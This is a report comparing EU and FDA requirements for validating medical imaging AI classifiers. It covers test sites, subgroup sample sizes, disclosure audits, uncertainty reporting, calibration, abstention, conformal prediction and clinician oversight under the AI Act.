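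The FDA and the EU AI Act use the word "validation" differently. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, explains that developers often use it for preparing data or tuning a model, while the FDA uses it for confirming that the finished product meets the requirements of its intended use. The AI Act follows the developers' usage. Article 3, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "validation data" as data for evaluating and tuning the model, and "testing data" as data for an independent evaluation before sale. An FDA reviewer may therefore count the validation set in a European technical file as development data.

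### EU rules on test populations

Article 61(1) of the MDR and Article 56(1) of the IVDR already require manufacturers to have evidence that the device performs as it should under the normal conditions of its intended use. Under Annex XIV of the MDR, the manufacturer must specify the target patient groups in its clinical evaluation plan. If it runs a clinical investigation, Annex XV requires the investigation plan to cover how well the participants represent the target population. Annex XIII of the IVDR has a similar requirement for clinical performance studies.

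These duties depend on what the manufacturer claims. A company that sells a breast cancer classifier for "women aged 50 to 69 attending screening" needs evidence for that group, while one that sells it for "adult women" also needs evidence for women in their thirties, whose denser breast tissue makes tumours harder to see. Neither regulation sets a minimum number of hospitals for testing a classifier, requires them to be different from the hospitals that supplied training data, or lists subgroups for which every classifier needs separate results. The notified body has to judge whether the evidence fits the claim.

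Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the data used to build the model, and will bind device manufacturers from 2 August 2028. Under Article 10(3), training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Where applicable, the data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system is intended to be used. A manufacturer can combine datasets to meet these standards, for example by filling gaps in one hospital's data with data from another.

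Under Article 10(4), the data must take account of the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, to the extent that the intended purpose requires. For example, a tuberculosis classifier might be developed in a country where the disease is common and sold in one where it is rare. A geographical difference would be that old scars from other lung diseases might cause false alarms more often in the second country. Using the same software to sort emergency patients rather than screen healthy people would be a functional difference. Once the duty applies, a manufacturer will be presumed to meet it under Article 42(1) if it trained and tested the system on data reflecting the intended setting.

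Article 10 also requires manufacturers to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, and to identify data gaps that prevent compliance. Under Article 13, which starts on the same date, the instructions for use must state the expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could change it. The instructions must also describe the datasets used and performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". A manufacturer with weak results for one group could use that wording to leave them out. The delegated acts due by August 2027 could still narrow both articles for medical devices.

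### US recommendations on sites, patients and subgroups

The FDA's advice is more specific than the EU's rules, but it is not binding. In its draft guidance, the FDA advises manufacturers to take test data from sites other than those used in development and to explain how they kept the data away from the developers. It generally considers a single site insufficient and gives at least three US clinical sites or health systems in different regions as an example of what may be appropriate. It also recommends a mix of settings, such as large academic hospitals and community hospitals.

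The FDA also advises manufacturers that test on patients outside the US to explain how those patients compare with US patients in demographics, medical practice, and the frequency and course of the disease. It warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices, because a model can be sensitive to unnoticed peculiarities of its data. This affects much of the industry. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that companies based outside the US had submitted 97 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

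The FDA recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, and sometimes by the user's skill level. A manufacturer needs enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically conclusive result only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, it should include "reasonable numbers" of patients from the subgroup, a term the FDA does not define. A manufacturer that has no demographic data should explain why its evidence is adequate without them.

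Subgroup evidence is binding where a device type's special controls require it, as they do for software that assesses suspicious lesions.

### Whether anyone must test the device at each hospital

None of these texts requires testing an imaging classifier's accuracy at each hospital that uses it. Article 10(4) of the AI Act concerns the kind of setting, so evidence from several community hospitals could support sales to hundreds of others. From August 2028, Article 26(4) will require hospitals that control the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A hospital could meet that duty by sending the software the right type of scan from the right type of patient, without measuring how often the result is correct.

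Under 42 CFR 493.1253, which is now in force, a US laboratory that introduces an FDA-cleared test must show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy before it reports patients' results, except for certain simple tests. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. A hospital radiology department, by contrast, can start using a classifier without any such check.

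### The same accuracy at a different prevalence

A classifier can keep its sensitivity and specificity at a new hospital and still be much less useful there, because its positive predictive value depends on prevalence. The table shows results for a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, applied to 1,000 patients at each of two clinics.

| | Specialist clinic | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
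| Prevalence | 10% | 1% |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 8% |

A manufacturer's published predictive value applies only at the disease prevalence in its study, but a hospital that knows its own prevalence can adjust the value without testing the classifier again.

This correction works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, and often they are not. Patients at a screening clinic tend to have earlier disease, which is harder to detect, so sensitivity may be lower. People without the disease at a specialist clinic are more likely to have other conditions that resemble it, so specificity may be lower. No formula can predict the size of these differences, so they have to be measured on suitable patients.

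### How many patients a subgroup result needs

Suppose a manufacturer reports that its classifier found 18 of 20 cases among patients over 80, a sensitivity of 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the software could be missing about 30% of cases in this age group. Finding 180 of 200 cases would give the same sensitivity but narrow the interval to about 85% to 93%.

These intervals come from the Wilson formula, where p is the observed sensitivity, n is the number of patients with the disease and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

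[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For larger samples, halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many patients. Only people with the disease count towards sensitivity, so the total number to test also depends on prevalence. Walston and colleagues used the formula to estimate how many patients a tuberculosis study needs to compare the sexes. With an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of plus or minus five percentage points, the study needs 139 people with tuberculosis of each sex. At a prevalence of 10%, that means testing 1,399 men and 1,399 women. One published study with that prevalence had 1,232 patients in total. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets in their analysis, 14 may have been too small for this comparison. The dataset with the lowest prevalence, 0.2%, would have needed 85,278 people of each sex.

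A manufacturer can reduce this cost by adding known cases of the disease from hospital archives. But these cases may be more advanced or clear-cut than those the software will be used on, which would make the test less representative.

The number of patients needed also grows quickly when subgroups are combined. Two sexes, four age bands and three makes of scanner give 24 combinations, and 139 cases in each would take 3,336 people with the disease. Even with enough patients, a manufacturer that checks 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm, so an isolated poor result needs a second test before anyone draws conclusions.

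### What manufacturers have disclosed about their tests

In 2021, Wu and colleagues published an audit of AI devices authorised by the FDA. According to *Towards Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Ultrasound Imaging*, they found that most evaluations were purely retrospective, and they recommended testing at several clinical sites, prospective studies and surveillance after sale. In Europe at about that time, 64 of 100 CE-marked AI products had no peer-reviewed studies of their performance, according to a review cited in *Tempering Expectations on the Medical Artificial Intelligence Revolution*.

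Three newer audits cover the summaries the FDA publishes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* goes back to 1995, Almarie and colleagues looked at a single year, and Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched summaries from 2021 to 2025 for *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*.

| Audit | Devices | Test sites | Patients and subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
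| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691, cleared up to July 2023 | 18.4% gave the number of sites | 4.5% gave demographics; 8.7% gave results by subgroup |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, authorised in 2024 | Not counted | 43.5% gave patients' sex; 15.5% gave race or ethnicity |
| Salih and colleagues | 519, cleared 2021–2025 | 33.5% had evidence from several sites or outside data | 25.0% had subgroup results or other evidence on bias |

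The percentages measure different things. Almarie and colleagues counted how often the number of women taking part was stated, which is much easier than reporting how accurate the device was for them. The figures from Salih and colleagues also look better than they should, because they exclude 586 of the original 1,105 summaries in which the researchers found no relevant evidence. Of all 1,105, only about 16% had evidence from several sites or outside data, and about 12% had evidence on subgroups or bias. These figures are more useful to a hospital that wants to know how likely it is to find such evidence, although the search relied mainly on keywords and may have missed some.

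The test populations that manufacturers disclosed were often small. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, the medians were four sites and 300 patients. If a third of 300 patients have the disease and half of those are women, the estimate of sensitivity for women is based on 50 cases. If the device detected 45 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 79% to 96%. In 13 of the 31 devices with demographic data, people from racial or ethnic minorities made up less than 20% of the test population, compared with roughly 40% of the US population.

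Disclosure has improved from a very low level. In the same audit, the share of devices with subgroup results rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards. Salih and colleagues found that the share of their summaries with evidence on subgroups or bias rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The share with evidence from several sites or outside data peaked at 45.5% in 2024 and then fell sharply.

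The research literature has not improved in the same way. Walston and colleagues collected 545 published studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on patients outside the development data. Of these studies, 392 included a breakdown of patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 included both patient numbers and accuracy for any of those groups, and only eight included both for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to include subgroup results, and company sponsorship made no clear difference. Pressure from FDA reviewers might explain why the agency's summaries improved and the journals did not, but none of these audits tested that.

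All these audits measure only what a buyer can find out. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, another audit, notes that companies may have given the FDA information that never became public. Buyers in the EU can usually find out even less, because they rarely see the notified body's file. In its draft, the FDA recommends that public summaries include the size and source of the datasets, patient demographics and how the manufacturer kept test data independent, though manufacturers could still leave out trade secrets.

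### Results at outside hospitals

The tuberculosis studies that Walston and colleagues analysed show how far results for commercial products can vary when researchers test them on new patients.

| Patients | Prevalence of tuberculosis | Reported sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 12,890 | 19.0% | 88% |
| 5,565 | 15.3% | 90% |
| 1,196 | 9.1% | 91% |
| 929 | 51.8% | 71% |

The last result is far below the others, and it is based on roughly 480 tuberculosis cases, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The studies used different products, thresholds and patients, so the gap cannot be attributed to the hospital alone. To isolate the hospital's effect, researchers would have to test one version of one product, at one threshold, at many hospitals with the same reference standard. Most products have no evidence close to this, and 135 of the 252 in the review had only one published validation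 study. Prospective evidence is even scarcer in radiology, where Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only three of 1,059 devices.

There is also some direct evidence that performance differs between ethnic groups. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a systematic review of 27 studies, reports lower sensitivity or more missed diagnoses among minority patients in some settings. The review mixes several kinds of research, including a study of who receives prostate MRI scans, which does not test a classifier. Almarie and colleagues cite a narrower review in which nine of 11 studies of AI in cardiology found significant differences between racial or ethnic groups. Such gaps clearly occur, but too few manufacturers and researchers publish the results needed to tell how often they occur in authorised products.

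### Whether wider testing before sale can replace local validation

One response to these gaps is to require manufacturers to test on more patients at more hospitals before sale. This is much more practical than having each hospital run its own test, because one good test serves every buyer. A hospital that screens 2,000 people a year for a disease with a prevalence of 1% sees only 20 cases, so a year of data would give an estimate about as imprecise as the 18 out of 20 above. The hospital would also have to pay for a reference standard, such as an expert panel. If 500 hospitals each did this, they would spend a great deal of money and get 500 imprecise estimates. Only someone who can combine data from many hospitals can measure accuracy in small subgroups.

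Testing a classifier at more hospitals reveals a problem only if at least one of those hospitals has it. Suppose a classifier works badly at one hospital in five, perhaps because of a particular scanner setting. The chance that three randomly chosen test sites would include none of the affected hospitals is 0.8³, or 51%. With ten sites, it falls to 11%. If only 2% of hospitals had the problem, the manufacturer would need 149 sites for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. It would also have to examine each site's results separately, because one bad site barely changes the average. These calculations assume that sites are chosen at random, but real test sites are hospitals that agreed to take part in research, and they may well have better equipment and more specialised staff than the rest.

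Some faults arise only when a hospital installs the software, and a manufacturer cannot test a connection to the hospital's systems before it is built. The FDA gives the example of a data field labelled "sex", which might contain sex at birth in the manufacturer's data and self-reported sex in the hospital's records. A hospital's image archive might compress scans more heavily than the archives at the test sites, or an installer might choose a different threshold where the product allows it.

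A local check can catch serious faults of this kind with few patients. Suppose a hospital runs the software on 20 confirmed cases and investigates if the software detects fewer than 15. If the true sensitivity is 90%, as the manufacturer measured, the chance of a needless investigation is only 1%. If a fault has reduced sensitivity to 50%, the check will catch it 98% of the time. But it would catch a moderate decline, to 80%, only about 20% of the time. The hospital can use stored scans of patients whose diagnosis it already knows, so the check need not delay the launch by a year. The hospital would also need scans from some healthy patients to check for excess false alarms.

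Local validation is therefore well worth doing to find installation faults and problems with unusual equipment, but there is little case for using it to measure performance in subgroups. Hospitals need the local check however much premarket testing was done, but they learn very little from it about how the software performs for, say, their patients over 80. For that they depend on the manufacturer's pooled results, which are usually not public. At present, the only way to get them is often to ask the manufacturer before signing a contract.

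Rare groups remain a problem under either approach. If one patient in 500 has a genetic condition that changes how the lungs look, a study of 10,000 people will include only about 20 patients with the condition, of whom perhaps two will have tuberculosis. In the EU, information about ethnicity is sensitive personal data, which makes it harder to collect, although the AI Act has an exception for detecting and correcting bias. A manufacturer could exclude the group from the intended purpose, but these patients would then go without the software, or doctors might use it on them anyway. It could instead disclose the gap in the instructions, but the FDA warns that disclosure alone may not adequately control a significant risk to a subgroup. The remaining option is to keep collecting cases from many hospitals after sale, which would also help with changes over time that a check at installation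 cannot detect.

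## How the rules treat uncertainty

A manufacturer that tests its classifier on enough patients at enough hospitals can estimate its average accuracy quite precisely. A doctor with a single result still has to decide how far to trust it, and average accuracy is only part of the answer. Four kinds of uncertainty are involved:

- The measured accuracy is uncertain because researchers test only a sample of patients, and another sample would give a slightly different figure.
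- The single result is uncertain because even an accurate classifier is wrong about some patients.
- The reference standard is uncertain because biopsies and expert panels also make mistakes.
- Unfamiliar inputs add uncertainty when a patient, image or sample is unlike anything in the training data.

Testing more patients narrows the uncertainty in the measured accuracy but may not reduce other kinds of uncertainty. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 includes a fictitious heart test, validated on 25,000 patients, with a positive predictive value of 55.3% (95% confidence interval 54.1% to 56.4%). This is a precise estimate that about 55 in every 100 flagged patients have the disease, but a doctor still can't tell whether a particular flagged patient is one of them.

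### Confidence intervals for measured accuracy

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives the example of a study of 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The test correctly identifies 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3% (95% confidence interval 74.3% to 93.2%), and 168 of the 169 people without the condition, a specificity of 99.4% (95% confidence interval 96.7% to 99.9%). If researchers repeated a study many times on new random samples of patients, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The agency recommends reporting the fraction beside the percentage so that readers can see how few cases a figure is based on.

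The 2025 draft recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates on the label. The FDA also advises manufacturers to judge a trial's success by the limit of the interval, because the central estimate alone ignores sampling error. If a study has several images per patient, the calculation should allow for their similarity. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of 500 images, five from each of 100 patients. Treating the images as independent gives an interval of 87% to 92%. If the five images from each patient always give the same result, the study effectively has only 100 observations, and the interval is 83% to 94%.

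Both FDA documents contain only recommendations, but confidence intervals are mandatory in the US for device types whose special controls require them, such as retinal diagnostic software.

EU law is vaguer about uncertainty. According to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the AI Act, Article 15(3) will require manufacturers to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use from 2 August 2028. Article 13 also covers circumstances that could change the accuracy, but neither article mentions confidence intervals. A manufacturer could print "sensitivity 90%" without revealing that the figure came from 18 of 20 cases, although a notified body might object that this is not the "complete" and "clear" information Article 13 requires. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage common measurement methods, which could eventually settle how uncertainty should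 be reported.

Device law already goes a little further. Section 15.1 of Annex I to the MDR requires manufacturers of diagnostic devices to indicate the "limits of accuracy". A confidence interval is an obvious way to do that, but the regulation does not require one. For sample-based tests, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), the IVDR, requires instructions to include repeatability and reproducibility and, where relevant, the threshold, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. The IVDR does not explicitly require confidence intervals either.

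### When the reference standard may be wrong

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which patients entered the study, not for errors in the labels used to judge the classifier. Suppose an expert panel with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% labels 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. It labels 135 patients as having the disease, 90 correctly and 45 wrongly. Measured against these labels, a classifier that was right about every patient would have a sensitivity of only 67%, because it would flag 90 of the 135, while one that copied all the panel's mistakes would score 100%. Testing ten times as many patients would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

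Where no reference standard exists, the FDA's 2007 guidance suggests that an expert panel might construct one without using the new test's results. If that is impossible, the manufacturer should compare its test with another method and report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. These are calculated the same way but have different names because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

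The guidance also rejects discrepant resolution. In this practice, a company compares its new test with an older one, sends only the disagreements to a third test, and changes the older test's result wherever the third test agrees with the new one. These changes can only increase agreement, because nobody rechecks the patients on whom the first two tests agreed. The estimate is fair only if the third test is a true reference standard and the company also applies it to some of those patients.

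For many imaging classifiers, the best available reference standard is the opinion of several doctors. In these cases, the 2025 draft recommends that manufacturers describe the uncertainty in that standard and how they handled equivocal or missing answers. The FDA also asks how many clinicians graded the cases, what information they had, how they settled disagreements and how much their gradings varied.

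Disagreement among the experts can considerably change the reported performance. Suppose a three-member panel labels 100 cases as diseased, 70 unanimously and 30 by two votes to one. The classifier flags 67 of the 70 and 18 of the 30, so its sensitivity is 85% overall, 96% on the unanimous cases and 60% on the disputed ones. Excluding the disputed cases would raise the reported sensitivity to 96% by leaving out the patients for whom doctors most need help, but counting them in full treats a 2–1 vote as certain. Reporting all three figures avoids both problems. None of the EU texts explicitly requires this, or any other account of how reliable the reference standard is.

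### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier trained on adults' chest X-rays will usually still give an answer for a child's X-ray. Even if it is accurate on adults, a model that can only divide its confidence between "disease" and "no disease" may assign 99% to one of them when its training data included no similar images.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the MDR, deals with this through risk management. The manufacturer must identify known and foreseeable hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and control them in a fixed order. Safe design comes first, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training. The manufacturer must also tell users about the risks that remain. For the child's X-ray, this order favours software that checks the patient's age and gives no result for a child, rather than a warning in the manual.

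The IVDR similarly requires manufacturers to disclose remaining risks. Its instructions for sample-based tests must also name substances and limitations that can affect performance, such as damaged blood cells or an old specimen. Although legislators clearly had chemical tests in mind, a manufacturer of software that reads tissue slides could apply the same rule to unusual stains.

From August 2028, Article 15(4) of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks, including inputs designed to cause a mistake. The text published by Osborne Clarke does not specify how a manufacturer should measure resilience or require the software to detect unfamiliar inputs.

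The FDA's draft is more practical. It recommends that the label list compatible equipment and acceptable ways of acquiring the images or signals. It also recommends that manufacturers test, according to risk, how foreseeable changes in the inputs affect the model's output. For example, small changes in lighting or camera angle might alter the result of a phone-based skin test. The draft also suggests warning users if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of the disease, which is useful to know when the model returns that diagnosis.

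### Whether the rules require a confidence score for each patient

Neither the EU's general rules nor the FDA's recommendations require a classifier to show a confidence score with each result. The closest EU provision is Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires the system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and the instructions to include, "where applicable", information for doing so. A clear explanation of what "disease detected" means could satisfy Article 13 without a score.

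In its draft, the FDA recommends that the public summary describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions", again only "as applicable". This recommendation doesn't require the manufacturer to show a number on the doctor's screen. The agency's fictitious heart test has just three outputs: disease present, disease unlikely, and an error message for recordings that fail a quality check.

| Uncertainty | MDR and IVDR (bind now) | AI Act (binds devices from 2 August 2028) | FDA guidance (recommends only) |
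|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | MDR: limits of accuracy; IVDR: performance figures in the instructions | Accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions | 95% confidence interval for every estimate |
| Single result | No score required | Output that users can interpret; no score required | Description of confidence in predictions, as applicable |
| Reference standard | No explicit duty to report its reliability | No explicit duty to report its reliability | Describe its uncertainty and any disagreement among experts |
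| Unfamiliar inputs | Control foreseeable risks, then warn of those that remain | Resilience to errors and inconsistencies | List compatible equipment and test foreseeable changes |

### Calibration

A classifier's score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of disease only if the scores are calibrated. Scores are calibrated if about 80% of patients who score 0.8 have the disease, and likewise for every other score. In symbols, P(disease | score = s) = s.

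To check calibration, researchers group test patients with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share who turn out to be ill. If 200 patients score around 80% but only 120 of them (60%) have the disease, the model is overconfident. The manufacturer can often correct this with a formula that converts raw scores into observed frequencies, fitted on patients who were not in the training data.

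Calibration is separate from the ability to tell sick and healthy patients apart. Halving every score and the threshold would leave sensitivity and specificity unchanged, but each score would state half the risk it did before. A model that gave every patient a score of 10% in a clinic where 10% are ill would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish the sick patients from the healthy ones.

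A calibrated score can also become wrong when the software moves to another clinic. If only the prevalence differs, the correction is:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new clinic ÷ odds of disease at the old clinic)

If a manufacturer calibrated its scores on a population where 10% of patients had the disease, a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 in that population. At a screening clinic where 2% have it, the odds fall to about 0.73 to 1, a probability of 42%. A device that still displayed 80% there would show nearly twice the patient's actual risk.

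The FDA's draft recommends that manufacturers explain any calibration of the model's output and lists calibration plots among the ways to evaluate a continuous risk score. The AI Act's articles on accuracy and instructions don't mention calibration. In the device regulations, the word refers only to adjusting an instrument.

### Abstention and missing results

A classifier can also abstain, which means it declines to answer because its score is too close to the threshold or the image is poor. Abstention can make a product safer if someone then examines the patient properly, but it also makes accuracy figures easy to misread.

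Suppose 100 patients have the disease. The device gives no result for 20 of them and detects the disease in 76 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 95% if the manufacturer leaves out the 20, but 76% if they count as missed. Another 900 patients are healthy. The device gives no result for 90 of them, clears 770 and wrongly flags 40.

| Patients without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
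| Left out | 95% (76 of 80) | 95% (770 of 810) |
| Counted as negative | 76% (76 of 100) | 96% (860 of 900) |
| Counted as positive | 96% (96 of 100) | 86% (770 of 900) |

The most useful row depends on what the clinic does with patients who get no result. If it sends them all to a specialist, the bottom row applies, and the clinic achieves high sensitivity but refers 90 more healthy people. If staff file the missing result and do nothing, the middle row applies.

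The FDA's 2007 guidance advises manufacturers not to discard equivocal results. One option is to report accuracy twice, counting these results once as positive and once as negative, as in the lower two rows. The guidance also advises manufacturers to state how many equivocal results occurred among patients with and without the condition. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, which explains one item of STARD, a voluntary checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, quotes a stricter example in which researchers counted every indeterminate result as an error. An indeterminate result in a patient with appendicitis was therefore counted as negative. Applied to the figures above, this method gives a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 86%.

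The 2025 draft applies the same thinking to automatic quality checks. The FDA imagines two phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects far more photographs as low quality. That app will appear more accurate, perhaps only because it has rejected the hard cases. The agency recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating accuracy with all of them counted as errors.

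The EU regulations and the AI Act have no comparable counting rule. The IVDR requires the instructions for self-tests to include advice on what to do after an indeterminate result, but EU rules do not explicitly require the same for tests used by professionals.

### Conformal prediction

A manufacturer that wants its software to abstain has to decide how uncertain is too uncertain. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting that limit. Instead of always naming one category, the software gives a set of categories that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. In the simplest version, the manufacturer:

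1. Trains the model and freezes it.
2. Runs it on new patients whose diagnosis is known, for example 99 of them.
3. Gives each of these patients an error score: 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct category.
4. Sorts the 99 error scores and takes the 90th smallest as the limit. In general, for n patients and a permitted error rate α, this is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
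5. For each future patient, includes every category whose error score would be no higher than the limit.

If the limit is 0.70, the software includes any category to which the model gives at least 30%. A patient with 85% for "disease" and 15% for "no disease" gets the single answer "disease". A patient with 55% and 45% gets both categories, which amounts to an abstention.

The guarantee holds because, if the future patient comes from the same population as the 99, that patient's error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore 90%, or slightly more if there are ties. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, or even good, because a poor model gives both categories more often.

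The argument depends on the patients being exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probabilities. Drift breaks this assumption. For example, if the hospital replaces its scanner and the model's errors grow, the old limit of 0.70 might cover only 75% of patients, and the software would still present its answers as before.

Even without drift, the 90% guarantee is only an average over all patients. With 100 sick and 900 healthy people, the method could reach 90% by including the correct category for 864 of the healthy but only 36 of the sick. A manufacturer can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each category, if it has enough confirmed cases of the disease. The guarantee also counts an answer that lists both categories as correct. If half of 1,000 patients get such an answer, all 100 permitted errors can fall among the other 500, so single-category answers would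 be right only 80% of the time.

None of the EU or US rules discussed here requires conformal prediction. A manufacturer could use it as a protective measure under the MDR, but would still have to show how accurate the classifier is when it gives a single answer, and how many patients don't get a single answer.

### Whether showing uncertainty improves decisions

Experiments give some support to showing probabilities, but the benefit depends on the task and on how good the probabilities are. *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) reports an experiment with 302 readers, most of them doctors. Seeing the AI's probability for each possible diagnosis raised their share of correct answers from 63.6% to 77.0%. This increase reflects the benefit of the whole AI output, so it doesn't show how much the probabilities added to a diagnosis given without them.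 The experiment also found that faulty AI output misled readers, including experts.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's 2020 study, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested the effect of showing people a model's confidence score by itself. The score helped them judge when to trust the model but did not make their decisions more accurate. The participants were lay people predicting strangers' incomes, so the result may not carry over to doctors, who often know things about a patient that the model does not.

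In the 2023 working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's probabilities for findings on chest X-rays. This did not consistently improve the radiologists' diagnoses, partly because they gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement.

Software can also use a confidence score to determine who should read a case, so the doctor doesn't have to interpret the number. Dvijotham and colleagues tested this in 2023 on past data from British breast screening. Their system, CoDoC, learned when to accept the AI's reading and when to defer to the clinicians. It reduced false positives by 25% with no increase in missed cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. These results come from a simulation that did not affect any patient's care, but they suggest that confidence scores may be more useful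 for allocating cases than for display.

### Whether per-patient uncertainty should be mandatory

One argument for requiring devices to show a score is that a threshold hides differences between patients. With a threshold of 50%, patients scoring 51% and 99% both get the result "disease". A radiologist with ten flagged scans and time to review only three urgently could use the scores to choose which three. The model has usually calculated the score already, so displaying it takes little extra work.

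The usual objection is that a poorly calibrated score misleads. A doctor may skip a second test because of an overconfident 95%, and a score that was accurate at the test sites can be far off at a clinic where the disease is more or less common. Checking calibration also takes many patients. If 80 of 100 patients who score around 80% have the disease, the confidence interval still runs from 71% to 87%, and the manufacturer needs about as many patients at other scores. In its draft, the FDA warns that explanations and visualisations can also "significantly mislead users" if manufacturers do not design and test them well.

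The risk that a score will sound more certain than it is gives regulators a good reason to require a calibration test before the score appears on screen. It is a weaker reason to leave scores out, since the word "disease" alone can also sound too certain. But it does count against requiring scores from every classifier. A retinal screening test leads to the same referral whether the score is 60% or 95%, and a patient who hears "60%" might decide not to go. A tested score could be useful in software that helps a radiologist assess a suspicious lesion, and in the US, special controls could require one for that type of device alone.

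The case is much stronger for requiring every manufacturer to publish confidence intervals, the share of patients who get no result, and accuracy with those patients counted both ways. Manufacturers can calculate all of this from studies they already run, and none of it requires a calibrated score.

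## Human oversight

A classifier that misses 10 cancers in 100 does less harm if a clinician finds some of those it misses. How many the clinician finds depends on which images they read, when they see the software's result and how much they trust it. From 2 August 2028, the EU's AI Act will require manufacturers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible and hospitals to provide it. The US has no such general rule and controls oversight mainly through the intended use that the FDA authorises.

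### Four roles for the clinician

| Clinician's role | Software errors the clinician can catch | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reads first, then sees the AI result as a second check | Missed cases and false alarms | Both overlook the same case, or the clinician dismisses a correct warning |
| Reads with the AI result in view | Missed cases and false alarms, if the result does not sway the clinician | The clinician accepts a wrong result |
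| Reads only what the AI selects | False alarms | Nobody sees the cases the AI wrongly cleared |
| Does not read | None | Every error stands until a later test or symptoms reveal it |

Reading the image before seeing the software's result protects the clinician's judgement best, but it saves no time. Hospitals with too few radiologists therefore have a strong reason to let the software choose which images people read, although people then have no chance of finding the cases it missed.

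The same software can support several of these roles. A hospital could buy a chest X-ray classifier as a second check and later, when workloads rise, let clinicians look at its result before they read the X-ray. The software and its standalone accuracy would not change, but the clinicians would probably catch fewer errors.

### How much a reader can add

Suppose a classifier flags 90 of 100 cancers. A clinician who reads every image and catches five of the 10 missed cancers raises the number detected to 95. A clinician who usually defers to the software and catches only one of them raises it to 91. If the clinician reads only flagged images, the number detected cannot exceed 90.

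These totals assume that the clinician never dismisses a correct flag. In general:

cancers found = 90 × (1 − d) + 10 × c

Here c is the share of the software's misses that the clinician catches, and d is the share of its correct flags that the clinician dismisses. If d is 3%, the careful clinician finds about 92 cancers and the deferential one finds about 88, which is fewer than the software finds alone. With these numbers, a clinician increases detection only if c is more than nine times d.

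A clinician can also catch the software's false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 45 healthy patients and a clinician clears 30 of them, those 30 avoid a needless follow-up.

The share of the software's missed cases that a clinician will catch is hard to predict from the clinician's own accuracy. A radiologist who finds 85% of all cancers unaided will usually find a smaller share of those the software missed, because a faint tumour is difficult for both. Only a study of the clinician and the software together can measure this share.

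### The AI Act's rules on oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The manufacturer can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the hospital to take, or do both. They must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

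- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

When a classifier takes three seconds per scan, the ability to stop it matters mostly for the department as a whole. Someone must be able to switch the software off when its results look wrong, and the department must be able to keep working without it.

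This list does not require a clinician to look at every image. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it sets no similar rule for diagnosis.

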